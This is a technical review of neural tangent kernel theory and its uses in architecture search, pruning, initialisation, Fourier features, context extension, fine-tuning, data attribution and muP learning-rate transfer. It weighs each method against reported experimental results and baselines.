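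KNAS does some training. It scores 100 random networks, trains the best 20 or 40 for 20 epochs, and keeps the most accurate. Xu and colleagues report that with 20 networks this is 50 times faster than fully training all 100. Training 20 networks instead of 100 makes it five times faster, and the short runs make it another ten times faster, since each takes about 220 seconds instead of 2,160. So the kernel can account for only the factor of five. To show that it contributes even this, Xu and colleagues would have to compare KNAS with short runs of 20 networks picked at random, and their main comparison doesn't include that baseline.

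### Beyond the first benchmark

Most of the early evidence for the kernel scores came from NAS-Bench-201. Mok, Na and colleagues reproduced the published correlations on that benchmark, then sampled about 1,000 networks from each of several other search spaces (*Demystifying the Neural Tangent Kernel from a Practical Perspective*, 2022). The table gives Kendall's τ between each score and final accuracy, with signs set so that a positive value means the score works as intended.

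| Search space | Mean | Condition number | Label alignment after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| DARTS | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| ENAS | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| NASNet | −0.08 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| AmoebaNet | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

A τ of 0.15 means ranking 57.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Even on NAS-Bench-201, the scores were unreliable among networks of similar quality, which a search has to choose between at the end. The scores also depended on the distribution of the initial weights. With a plain Gaussian instead of the usual schemes, which adjust the variance to the size of the layer, the correlation for the mean fell almost to zero.

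Mok and colleagues blame the assumption that the kernel stays fixed. In the networks they tracked, the kernel's correlation with its initial value fell rapidly in the first few epochs, much as it did in the ResNet that Fort and colleagues studied. They therefore proposed computing a score called label-gradient alignment after a little training. It is the correlation between the entries of the kernel matrix and those of a second matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of images from the same class and a −1 for every other pair. The alignment is high when an update on one picture of a cat affects the outputs for other cat pictures more than the outputs for dog pictures. After one epoch, label-gradient alignment beat both scores computed at initialisation in every search space they tested.

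After one epoch of training, the network's accuracy is also available as a much simpler score. These correlation tests don't include it, so they show that a slightly trained kernel is more informative than an untrained one, but not that the kernel is still needed once training has begun.

### Counting parameters

The score that takes the least compute is the number of weights in the network. In *Revisiting Training-free NAS Metrics* (2023), Yang, Yang and colleagues drew 100 random networks from NAS-Bench-201, chose the one with the most parameters, and compared it with the networks selected using other scores. The first three rows of the table are their averages over repeated runs. The other rows come from Chen and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, who used different GPUs, so the times are only roughly comparable. ImageNet-16-120 is a version of ImageNet reduced to tiny images and 120 classes.

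| Choice of network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-16-120 | Search time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most parameters | 93.2% | 70.2% | 41.6% | 3 seconds |
| Lowest condition number | 91.9% | 66.6% | 41.4% | 181 seconds |
| TE-NAS, rerun | 93.2% | 70.4% | 42.3% | 682 seconds |
| TE-NAS, original report | 93.9% | 71.2% | 42.4% | 1,558 seconds |
| KNAS, training 40 networks | 93.4% | 71.1% | 45.1% | 8,800 seconds |
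| Random search, training 100 networks | 93.6% | 71.3% | 44.9% | 216,000 seconds |
| ResNet, designed by hand | 94.0% | 70.9% | 43.6% | none |
| Best network in the benchmark | 94.4% | 73.5% | 47.3% | |

The parameter count did better than the condition number and about as well as the rerun of TE-NAS. Combining the count with the condition number didn't help much. Accuracy fell slightly on both CIFAR datasets and rose by 0.8 points on ImageNet-16-120, where results varied by several points from run to run. The hand-designed ResNet is hard for any of these methods to beat. Even in the original report, TE-NAS beat it on only one of the three datasets.

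Parameter count predicts accuracy so well here partly because of how the benchmark is built. Of the five operations, only the convolutions have weights, and a 3×3 convolution has nine times as many as a 1×1. Counting parameters therefore amounts to counting convolutions, and a cell made mostly of pooling and copying can't learn much.

Yang and colleagues argue that the training-free scores work mainly because they track size. Among networks with identical parameter counts, the scores did much worse, and one based on linear regions did worse than picking at random. Their case is less complete for the kernel's condition number. Its τ with the parameter count was 0.30 on NAS-Bench-201, compared with 0.56 for the linear-region score, so size probably doesn't explain all of its correlation with accuracy. NASI's trace depends on size more directly, because it adds up one squared gradient entry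 for every weight and every image. Shu and colleagues themselves note that it usually grows with the number of parameters.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses self-attention to combine information from all of them. Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *When Training-Free NAS Meets Vision Transformers*, trained 100 random networks from each of two search spaces and tested four kernel scores. For pure transformers, τ ranged from −0.05 to 0.07. For hybrids with convolutional layers, the highest τ was 0.14. With 100 networks, a score unrelated to accuracy would typically have a τ within about 0.07 of zero, so the pure-transformer results are what chance would produce.

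Their explanation is that the kernel mostly measures how well a network learns smooth, low-frequency patterns, while transformers also need fine detail to recognise objects. To support this, they varied only the self-attention layers, which smooth their input, and τ rose by 0.28 and 0.24 in the two spaces. They then multiplied the NTK by a second kernel that is sensitive to high frequencies. At about 5.8 million parameters, the network chosen using this modified score reached 75.6% on ImageNet, against 74.7% for a training-based search that took 30 times as much computation. The two networks were nearly the same size, so parameter count can't explain the difference. Of two networks chosen using the modified score at around 54 million parameters, one was slightly worse than its training-based counterpart and the other slightly better.

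*Auto-scaling Vision Transformers without Training* (2022) had already used the ordinary condition number to search for transformers, in seven GPU-hours on ImageNet. The condition number only supplemented another training-free score, so the method's results are weak evidence that the kernel can pick an architecture.

### Pruning before training

Pruning removes weights from a network to save computation. Most methods prune a trained network, which saves computation when the network is used but not when it is trained. *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow* (Wang, Zhang and Grosse, 2020) introduced GraSP, which prunes at initialisation instead.

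Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss falls at the rate g · g, which Wang and colleagues call the gradient flow. Removing a weight θ_q changes this rate by approximately

−2 θ_q (Hg)_q

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. GraSP computes this quantity for every weight and removes the weights with the highest values, those whose loss would slow training least or even speed it up.

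The kernel provides the justification. For a squared loss, with e the list of errors on the training examples,

g · g = eᵀ Θ e = Σᵢ λᵢ (uᵢ · e)²

where λᵢ and uᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the NTK matrix. Preserving the gradient flow therefore keeps the kernel large along the errors that the network has to correct. This identity is exact at any width. Infinite-width theory comes in when Wang and colleagues argue that the initial kernel describes the whole of training, for which they rely on the experiments by Lee and colleagues with wide residual networks.

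GraSP did well at high sparsity. With 90% of its weights removed, a 50-layer ResNet reached 68.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 62.0% for SNIP, an earlier method that keeps the weights with the largest immediate effect on the loss. The unpruned network reached 75.7%. On CIFAR-10, a smaller ResNet with 99.5% of its weights removed reached 80.5%, compared with 50.1% for random pruning.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, tested whether GraSP's accuracy depends on which individual weights it removes. They kept the fraction of weights GraSP removed from each layer, such as 70% of one and 95% of another, but shuffled which weights were removed within each layer. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. Drawing new initial values for the remaining weights didn't change accuracy. Neither did inverting the scores, so that the weights GraSP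 ranks as most important were removed first. Inverting SNIP's scores did reduce accuracy, as expected if those scores measure something useful.

GraSP's large lead over random pruning could come entirely from removing different fractions of different layers, since random pruning removes about the same fraction from each. Random pruning with GraSP's own fractions is a fairer baseline, and GraSP doesn't beat it. SNIP passed the inversion test but was as insensitive as GraSP to shuffling which weights were removed within each layer. All the methods that prune at initialisation were less accurate than the older method of training the network and then removing its smallest weights, which does become less accurate when its choices are shuffled. SNIP improved when Frankle and colleagues applied it after some training, but GraSP did not.

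Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, found that neither reinitializing nor shuffling changes the distribution of the surviving weights much. Under infinite-width theory, that might be enough to explain the immunity. The limiting kernel depends on the variance of each layer's weights and not on the particular random draw, and randomly removing a fixed fraction of a wide layer mainly lowers that variance. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect any individual weight to matter before training. It might still help in choosing how much to remove from each layer, but GraSP's derivation is about individual weights.

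### Kernels of infinitely wide networks as tools

The methods discussed so far use the kernels of finite networks. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Infinite-Width NTKs for Characterizing and Improving Model Training* (DeOliveira, Gerych and Rundensteiner, 2025) instead computes the infinite-width kernel from its formula and applies it to four tasks, all before training. Computing the kernel matrix for one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 took 153 seconds, while training a very wide finite version for 100 epochs took about 54,000 seconds. For the deeper VGG-19, computing the kernel was only about three times as fast as training.

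One way to choose an architecture is to project the images onto the kernel's weakest eigenvectors and measure how well the classes separate. This method correctly favoured a convolutional network for recognising shapes and a fully connected one for a task that depends only on the position of a bright pixel. It also ranked seven architectures on CIFAR-10 and put the best one first. It ordered four of the 21 pairs wrongly, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.62. A random ranking would do at least as well about 3.5% of the time. The result is encouraging, but seven networks is a very small sample, and the comparison doesn't test whether ranking by parameter count would do as well.

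Their second tool compares different sets of labels for the same images, using a quantity built from Yᵀ Θ⁻¹ Y, where Y is the matrix of labels. In the kernel regime, this measures how far the weights must move to fit the labels. On four datasets, it correctly predicted that training loss would be higher with more label noise. It also gave by far the best score to a labelling that puts every image in the same class, so a good score indicates labels that are easy to fit but may be wrong.

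The same matrix predicts which classes a network will learn first. Agreement between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.96 for MNIST, 0.73 for CIFAR-10 and 0.56 for CIFAR-100, where 1 means the rankings are identical. The predictions were best on the easiest data, as in the comparisons between finite networks and their kernels.

The fourth tool is meant to correct wrong labels. In DeOliveira and colleagues' tests on MNIST, it did worse than BARE, a method that trains a network, although they describe the two as equivalent in performance. With 30% of the labels wrong, the kernel method restored 86% of them and BARE restored 96%. With 70% wrong, the kernel method restored 25% and BARE restored 80%. On CIFAR-10 the kernel method restored between 9% and 16%, where random relabelling would restore about 10%, and BARE gave no usable result.

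Finding wrong labels worked better than correcting them. An earlier method flagged suspicious examples using the kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer network, and DeOliveira and colleagues replaced that kernel with one from a convolutional network. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, checking the most suspicious fifth of the images uncovered 54% of the errors with the old kernel and 60% with the new one, compared with the 20% that checking a random fifth would uncover.

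## Which design ideas from infinite-width theory have held up?

The kernel-based optimisers, exploration rules and architecture searches relied on a real network's kernel staying nearly fixed during training. Other ideas from infinite-width theory make weaker assumptions. Some concern only the network before training, where the central limit theorem applies most directly. In others, researchers use the kernel to work out why a network learns something slowly, then tune the remedy by experiment. In a third group, they linearise a network that has already learned its features and measure how well the linear version predicts.

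### How large should the initial weights be?

An untrained network multiplies its input by random weights at every layer, so a small error in the size of the weights compounds with depth. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, worked out the right size for ReLU networks. Let y be the total arriving at a neuron with n inputs x, and let the weights w be independent with mean zero. The cross terms average to zero, which leaves

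Var(y) = n × Var(w) × (average of x²)

The inputs x are the previous layer's weighted sums after ReLU has set the negative half of them to zero, so the average of x² is half the previous layer's variance. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance by n × Var(w)/2, which keeps it constant if Var(w) = 2/n. An older rule, Var(w) = 1/n, halves the variance at every layer, shrinking it by a factor of about a billion over 30 layers. Almost the same calculation applies to the gradients in the backward pass.

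In the experiments by He and colleagues, the new initialization rule made very deep networks trainable but didn't make shallower ones more accurate. A 30-layer network learned with the new rule and stalled completely with the old one. At 22 layers both rules worked, though the new one lowered the error sooner. At 14 layers the final ImageNet errors were nearly identical, at 33.8% and 33.9%.

This calculation holds at any width. Hanin and Rolnick (2018) proved in *How to Start Training* that a variance of 2/n preserves the average squared size of the signal without assuming infinite width. Infinite width matters for the claim that an individual network is close to the average. A deep, narrow network is not close to it, because the fluctuations between layers grow exponentially with the sum of 1/width over the layers, the quantity that Hanin and Nica later found in the NTK.

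Hanin and Rolnick tested this by measuring how long networks took to reach 20% accuracy on MNIST. Networks that alternated between 30 and 10 neurons per layer took about as long as networks with 15 neurons in every layer, which have the same sum of 1/width across layers. Networks with 20 neurons in every layer have as many neurons in total as the alternating ones but a smaller sum, and they trained faster at every depth.

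One can also find the right size for the initial weights by measurement. In *All you need is a good init*, Mishkin and Matas (2015) started from orthogonal weight matrices, passed data through the network and rescaled each layer until its output had a variance of one. Their networks matched or beat those trained with standard methods. The theory makes this measurement unnecessary, but the benefit comes from the stable signal, which either method can provide.

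### Keeping inputs distinguishable

A signal can keep its size and still lose its information. If every image produces nearly the same values in the last layer, the network has nothing to learn from. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, followed the correlation between two inputs from layer to layer, treating the values in each wide layer as Gaussian. The result depends on

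χ = σ² × average of φ′(√q z)²

where σ² is n times the weight variance, φ′ is the slope of the nonlinear function, q is the variance at which the signal settles, and z is a standard Gaussian variable. The network is in the ordered phase, where inputs become more alike, if χ is below 1, and in the chaotic phase if χ is above 1.

The squared size of the gradient also changes by a factor of χ per layer. Over 100 layers, it shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size if χ is 0.9, and grows nearly 14,000-fold if χ is 1.1. In the ordered phase, differences between inputs fade over a depth scale of roughly −1/ln χ layers, which is about 10 layers when χ is 0.9, about 100 when it is 0.99, and infinite when it is exactly 1. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of many depths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found them trainable only when their depth was not much greater than this scale. The theory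 also predicts that any amount of dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, removes the critical point and so limits the trainable depth.

In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) extended the theory to convolutional networks and used it to train very deep ones without normalisation or shortcuts, the links that carry a layer's input past it. Setting χ to 1 controls only the average effect of a layer, so some directions in the signal can still shrink while others grow. They therefore used orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. A 4,000-layer network with orthogonal weights reached 95% accuracy on MNIST after 10,000 steps, while one with Gaussian weights was still below 60% after 90,000.

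The theory also predicted that ordinary convolutional weights would gradually blur away spatial detail. The remedy was to initialise all the weights in each filter to zero except those at its centre. With this change, a 10,000-layer network reached 99% accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, while a 2,048-layer network without it reached only about 70% on CIFAR-10.

These networks had just 128 channels, so they were far deeper than they were wide, and infinite-width predictions should fail at that shape for Gaussian weights. Orthogonal matrices probably prevented this failure. An orthogonal matrix preserves length exactly at any width, so it adds none of the random fluctuations that accumulate in a deep Gaussian network.

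Accuracy stopped rising after tens or hundreds of layers. Xiao and colleagues concluded that shortcut connections and normalisation probably do more than make training possible.

### Replacing shortcuts by shaping the kernel

Later work tested that conclusion by trying to give plain networks the initial kernel of a good residual network. Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, shifted and rescaled each activation function to keep the kernel well behaved throughout the network's depth. With K-FAC, an approximate natural gradient method, their plain networks trained about as fast as ResNets but generalised slightly worse.

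Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, adapted the method to ReLU-like functions. In their formula for infinitely wide ReLU networks, two inputs with a cosine similarity of 0 reach a similarity of about 0.87 after 10 layers and 0.99 after 50. To slow this rise, they let negative values through at a reduced slope, and chose the slope so that the similarity at the end of the network was 0.9 or 0.95, whatever its depth. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after 90 epochs, with K-FAC and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

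| Network | 50 layers, K-FAC | 50 layers, SGD | 101 layers, K-FAC | 101 layers, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet | 76.4% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| Plain, ReLU with χ = 1 | 72.6% | 63.7% | 71.8% | 41.6% |
| Plain, shaped kernel | 74.6% | 71.0% | 74.2% | 70.0% |
| Shaped kernel with shortcuts, no normalisation | 76.4% | 76.0% | 77.8% | 77.3% |

Shaping the kernel helped every plain network, by 28 points in the hardest case, and made normalisation almost unnecessary in networks with shortcuts. Removing the shortcuts still reduced accuracy, although training for 180 epochs with K-FAC narrowed the gap to 0.6 points at 50 layers and 1.7 at 101. Zhang and colleagues proved that their plain network initially transforms similarities exactly as a certain residual network does. The remaining gap therefore probably comes from what happens during training, which the initial kernel doesn't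 describe.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to treat this way. Their attention layers replace each position in a text with a weighted average over other positions, and repeated averaging makes all the positions alike unless shortcuts prevent it. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) reports that removing all the shortcuts from a 124-million-parameter model raised its validation loss from 4.58 to 7.58.

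He, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, designed initial attention patterns that together keep positions distinct at any depth. Their transformers, without shortcuts or normalisation, matched standard ones after about five times as many training steps. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, trained 24-layer models without shortcuts by combining orthogonal initial weights with stronger optimisers. These models did slightly worse at full precision but lost much less accuracy when their numbers were rounded to a few bits.

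Networks without shortcuts may have a use, but the theory has done more to explain shortcuts than to replace them. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) uses the same kind of analysis to calculate how strong the shortcuts must be for a transformer of a given depth to train.

### Why networks blur fine detail

Some networks store a single image. They take a pixel's position and output its colour, and training on some of the pixels lets them fill in the rest. The same approach works for medical scans and three-dimensional scenes. However, a fully connected network produces a blurred picture when it is given raw coordinates.

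Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues explained this with the NTK in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* (2020). In the kernel regime, patterns of error with small eigenvalues shrink slowly. For an ordinary network that takes raw coordinates as input, the eigenvalues fall rapidly as the patterns become finer. If a broad gradient of colour has an eigenvalue of 1 and a fine texture has an eigenvalue of 0.0001, the network needs 10,000 times as many steps to learn the texture. This tendency to learn coarse patterns first is called spectral bias.

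The remedy is to replace the coordinates v with a list of waves, cos(2πb·v) and sin(2πb·v), for many frequencies b. Two points 0.01 apart have almost the same raw coordinates, but at a frequency of 50 they are half a cycle apart, so the cosine can go from 1 to −1. The kernel then depends only on the difference between two positions, and higher frequencies make it narrower, which raises the eigenvalues of fine patterns. If the frequencies are too high, the network fits the training pixels but predicts the pixels between them badly.

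Tancik and colleagues compared raw coordinates with two sets of waves. The first, positional encoding, uses regularly spaced frequencies along each axis, a method earlier researchers had found by experiment. The second, which was new, draws frequencies at random from a Gaussian distribution. The scores are in decibels, and an increase of 10 decibels means the squared error falls to a tenth.

| Task | Raw coordinates | Positional encoding | Random frequencies |
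|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.3 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Images of text | 18.4 | 27.6 | 30.5 |
| 3D brain scans (MRI) | 26.1 | 32.2 | 34.5 |
| New views of a 3D scene | 22.4 | 25.3 | 25.5 |

Most of the improvement was available before the kernel explanation. The theory explained why the trick worked and led to a better version, which helped a lot with text and scans but very little with 3D scenes.

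The assumptions held better on some tasks than on others. On one-dimensional signals, with 1,024 neurons per layer and 32 training points, the kernel equations accurately predicted how the frequencies would affect training and test error. Tancik and colleagues could even choose how strongly to weight each frequency by minimising the predicted error. In the realistic tasks, they used 256 neurons per layer and the Adam optimiser, which their approximation doesn't cover. They knew from the kernel theory that the scale of the frequencies mattered, but they had to choose it by trying several values on held-out data, because gradient descent hardly changed the frequencies when these were trainable.

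### Stretching a language model's context

Researchers applied the same reasoning to language models in 2023. Many of these models use a scheme called RoPE, which encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers. Each pair turns through an angle equal to the position times the pair's frequency. The fastest pair typically turns by one radian per token and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian. If a model is trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, the slow pairs reach larger angles in longer texts than they did in training, and the model often fails on those texts.

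Position interpolation, an early remedy, divides every position by the same number. To reach 16,384 tokens, it divides by four, so the fastest pair turns by only a quarter of a radian between neighbouring tokens. Drawing on the work on Fourier features, a developer writing as bloc97 argued that this discards the high frequencies a network needs to tell nearby positions apart. "NTK-aware" interpolation, the alternative, leaves the fastest frequency almost unchanged, divides the slowest by four, and divides those in between by intermediate amounts. *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024), a survey, reports that Code Llama and an early Qwen model used this method.

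Nobody needed to calculate a neural tangent kernel to devise the NTK-aware rule, and the theory behind it describes small networks that learn from raw coordinates. That theory suggested which frequencies to protect, but not exactly how to treat the others. Some pairs rotate too slowly to complete a full circle in the original context. The rule divides the frequencies of most of these pairs by less than four, so they still reach unfamiliar angles.

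*YaRN* (2023) revised the rule by counting how many times each pair turns within the original context. Pairs that turn many times keep their frequency, pairs that turn less than once have theirs divided by the full amount, and the rest get a mixture of the two. YaRN also adjusts how sharply the model concentrates its attention. The survey reports that YaRN needed 2.5 times fewer training steps than the earlier methods, and that models with 7 and 13 billion parameters scored above 99% on a retrieval test across 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek later used it to extend the context of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The advice to preserve high frequencies has survived, but the rule for the other frequencies now comes from the range of angles the model saw in training.

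### Fine-tuning as a nearly linear problem

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. It is likely to be closer to linear than training from scratch, because a pretrained model often starts close to the target, which makes training lazier by the criterion of Chizat and colleagues. The pretrained model's kernel also already contains learned features.

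Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, on 14 language tasks with few training examples. They computed the empirical NTK of the pretrained model and compared kernel regression with real fine-tuning. The two often behaved alike when the task was phrased as filling in a missing word, such as "great" or "terrible" after a film review. The model had already learned to fill in words during pretraining, so it needed only a small adjustment. The two did not agree on every task, and the tests provide little evidence about long fine-tuning on large datasets, where the weights can change more.

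*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) makes a weaker assumption, that the relative influence of examples on one another changes slowly. It describes one training step at a time, using the model's current kernel. This analysis explains why too much preference training, which is meant to raise the probability of preferred answers and lower that of rejected ones, can make even the preferred answers less likely. Lowering the probability of an answer that is already very unlikely moves most of the freed probability to whatever the model currently favours, which may be neither answer.

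This qualitative account of one failure can hold even if the kernel changes during fine-tuning. Kernel regression can replace fine-tuning only if the kernel stays fixed throughout, so anyone who wants to make that replacement has to check this for their model and task.

### Tracing a prediction to its training data

Data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if particular examples were missing from its training set. The direct method, retraining the model without those examples, takes too much computation for large models. Simon and colleagues list data attribution among the practical uses that theory has begun to support.

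Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) developed one such method in *TRAK*. It linearises a classifier around its final weights, so it uses the kernel after training and includes all the features the network has learned. For a linear classifier, there is a standard approximation to the effect of leaving out one example. Applied to the linearised network, it gives training example i the following influence on the output for a new input x:

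g(x)ᵀ (GᵀG)⁻¹ gᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

g(x) and gᵢ are the network's gradients at the new input and at the training example, G is the matrix of training gradients, and pᵢ is the probability the network gives to the correct answer on example i. The influence is large if the two gradients point in similar directions and few other examples share that direction. An example that the network gets right with 99% confidence has a factor of only 0.01, because it contributes little to the final weights.

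Each gradient has as many entries as the network has weights, so the method first compresses the gradients with a random projection, which roughly preserves their inner products. It also averages over several trained networks, because an example's influence varies between training runs.

Park and colleagues tested the scores by training many networks on random subsets of the data and measuring the correlation between each network's actual output on a given test example and the output the scores predicted. With a handful of trained models, TRAK matched methods that need thousands. The correlations were still well below 1, so the scores are more useful for finding influential groups of examples than for predicting exactly what a retrained network would do.

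## How did a feature-learning limit come to set learning rates for large language models?

A developer has to choose a learning rate before training a language model, and the best choice depends on the model's size. Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of µP Learning Rate Transfer*, trained models of three widths in the standard parameterisation and tried five learning rates on each. The best rate was 1/64 at width 128, 1/256 at width 512 and 1/1,024 at width 2,048, so it fell to a quarter each time the width quadrupled. The widest model had a loss of 2.74 at its own best rate, but 7.25 at the rate that was best for the narrowest model.

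Trying five learning rates on a large model takes five training runs, and the best rate depends on other settings, such as the size of the initial weights. Learning rate transfer avoids most of this computation by searching on a small model and reusing the best rate on the large one. This works only if the best rate stays the same as the model gets wider. Theorists designed the muP parameterisation to have this property.

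### Balancing the layers

The theory comes from Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. A network with one input, one output and n linear neurons is enough to show the problem it solves:

f(x) = (Σᵢ vᵢuᵢ) x

In the standard parameterisation, each uᵢ starts at a size of about 1 and each vᵢ at about 1/√n. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 adds θvᵢ to uᵢ and θuᵢ to vᵢ, where θ depends on the error and the input. The sum in brackets then becomes

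Σ vᵢuᵢ + θ Σ uᵢ² + θ Σ vᵢ² + θ² Σ uᵢvᵢ

At width n, Σ uᵢ² is about n and Σ vᵢ² is about 1. At a width of 256, the update to the output weights v therefore changes the output by 256θ, while the update to the input weights u changes it by only θ. Dividing the learning rate by 256 reduces the output weights' contribution to θ but also reduces the input weights' contribution to θ/256, so no single learning rate suits both layers in a wide network.

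In muP, the output weights of a network of width n start at about 1/n instead of 1/√n. The learning rate is 1/n for the output weights and n for the input weights. With these settings, each layer's update changes the output by about θ at any width.

Yang and Hu studied all the parameterisations in which the initial weights, multipliers and learning rates scale as powers of the width. They proved that if training is stable and the network learns at all, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. Of the parameterisations that allow feature learning, muP is the one in which every layer receives the largest update that keeps training stable. With one hidden layer, muP is equivalent to the scaling with an output factor of 1/n.

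They also computed the muP limit exactly for Word2Vec, an early method of learning word meanings from text. The muP limit did better than the kernel limit on word analogies, and finite networks approached its performance as they grew wider.

### The rules for Adam

Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Each weight therefore moves by about the learning rate η at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues derived muP for Adam from three requirements: the values inside the network should neither vanish nor explode as width grows, its output should not explode, and every layer should learn as fast as the first two requirements allow.

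Consider a hidden layer with n inputs xⱼ, each of size about 1. Random initial weights of size 1/√n keep each neuron's total near 1, because their contributions largely cancel. The updates don't cancel. The gradient of the weight from input j to neuron i is δᵢxⱼ, where δᵢ measures how the loss responds to neuron i. If Adam keeps only the sign of this gradient, the weight changes by −η sign(δᵢ) sign(xⱼ). On the same input, the neuron's total then changes by

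−η sign(δᵢ) Σⱼ |xⱼ|

All n terms have the same sign, so the change is about ηn. To keep it the same at every width, η must be proportional to 1/n.

The embedding layer is different because it looks up numbers instead of adding up n terms. It stores a list of n numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary. Each number is a single weight, so an Adam step changes it by η at any width. A learning rate proportional to 1/n would leave the embeddings of a very wide model almost untrained.

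The output layer does add up n terms, so its learning rate must also be proportional to 1/n. Its initial weights must be smaller than usual, because training moves the last hidden layer's values in directions that line up with the output weights. With weights of size 1/√n, this movement would change the output by about n × 1/√n = √n.

Normalisation layers multiply each hidden value by a trainable gain and add a trainable bias. Each of these parameters acts on a single value, so its learning rate stays the same as width grows. Attention layers compare a query and a key, each a list of d numbers, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The sum is usually divided by √d, which is appropriate if the products have random signs. Training makes queries and keys correlated, so muP divides by d instead.

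| Part of the model | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, muP | Adam learning rate, standard | Adam learning rate, muP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | constant | constant | constant | constant |
| Hidden layers | 1/n | 1/n | constant | proportional to 1/n |
| Output layer | 1/n | 1/n² | constant | proportional to 1/n |
| Normalisation | none (gains start at 1, biases at 0) | the same | constant | constant |
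| Attention scores | divided by √d | divided by d | | |

Published versions of these rules can look different and still be equivalent. Under Adam, multiplying a layer's output by a fixed factor does not change training if the developer divides the layer's initial weights and learning rate by the same factor. Some software therefore divides the model's output by n and keeps the initial variance and learning rate of the output weights constant as n grows.

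### From width 256 to width 4,096

Suppose a small model of width 256 uses the standard scaling, and a search finds that its best learning rate is 0.008. The large model is 16 times as wide. Both have four attention heads (separate sets of queries and keys), so d, the length of each query and key vector, grows from 64 to 1,024.

| Setting | Width 256 | Width 4,096, muP | Width 4,096, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
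| Learning rate, embedding and normalisation | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Learning rate, hidden and output layers | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 0.008 |
| Typical initial hidden weight | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| Typical initial output weight | 0.0625 | 0.0039 | 0.0156 |
| Factor multiplying attention scores | 1/8 | 1/128 | 1/32 |

With the standard settings, each update changes the hidden values 16 times as much as in the small model. Lowering the rate to 0.0005 everywhere would correct this, but the embeddings would then learn 16 times too slowly. This is why Yang and colleagues expect a wide muP model to beat a standard one even when the standard one uses its best single learning rate.

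A toy problem shows why the settings should transfer. The task is to choose a number c that minimises the average of some function of c(x₁ + … + xₙ), where the x's are independent random numbers with mean zero. The sum has a typical size of √n, so the best c depends on n. If we write c as α/√n and choose α instead, the problem approaches a fixed limit as n grows, so the best α for 100 terms is nearly the best for 10,000.

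Transferring a learning rate from a small network to a large one is useful only if the best learning rate stabilizes at a width beyond which the loss still improves, which a limit doesn't guarantee. If the small network were already close to its limit in every respect, there would be no reason to train the large one. Yang and colleagues found that the best learning rate does stabilize this early, but called the reason a theoretical puzzle.

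### The experiments in *Tensor Programs V*

Yang and colleagues tuned small proxy models and copied the settings to larger target models. The table compares their results with those from settings that other developers had already published. A better model has a lower loss or a higher BLEU score, which measures how closely its translations match human ones.

| Target | Proxy parameters | Target parameters | Transferred settings | Existing settings |
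|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | 4 million | 40 million | 35.3 BLEU | 35.4 BLEU |
| English–German translation | 15 million | 211 million | 26.3 BLEU | 26.4 BLEU |
| BERT-base | 13 million | 110 million | loss 1.970 | loss 1.995 |
| BERT-large | 13 million | 350 million | loss 1.683 | loss 1.731 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion version | 40 million | 6.7 billion | loss 1.98 | loss 2.03 |

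In each of the first four cases, training diverged when the small model's settings were copied without muP. One search found settings for both sizes of BERT, a 2018 language model, and used about as much compute as training BERT-large once.

The hyperparameter search for GPT-3 used 467 trials on a model of width 256, each with 4 or 16 billion tokens instead of the full 300 billion. It took about 7% of the compute needed to train the target model, which had a width of 4,096. Running the same shortened trials on the target model would have taken about 11 times as much compute as training it in full.

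The finished model performed about as well as the original 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, but this is weaker evidence for muP than it seems. Yang and colleagues retrained the 6.7-billion-parameter model with its original settings as a baseline, but discovered afterwards that it encoded word positions differently from the muP model. The two models also followed different learning rate schedules, and the muP model used 32-bit arithmetic, after training frequently diverged at 16 bits, while the baseline used 16-bit. Nobody searched for the best learning rate at full size, so the experiment shows that the transferred rate was good, but not that it was the best.

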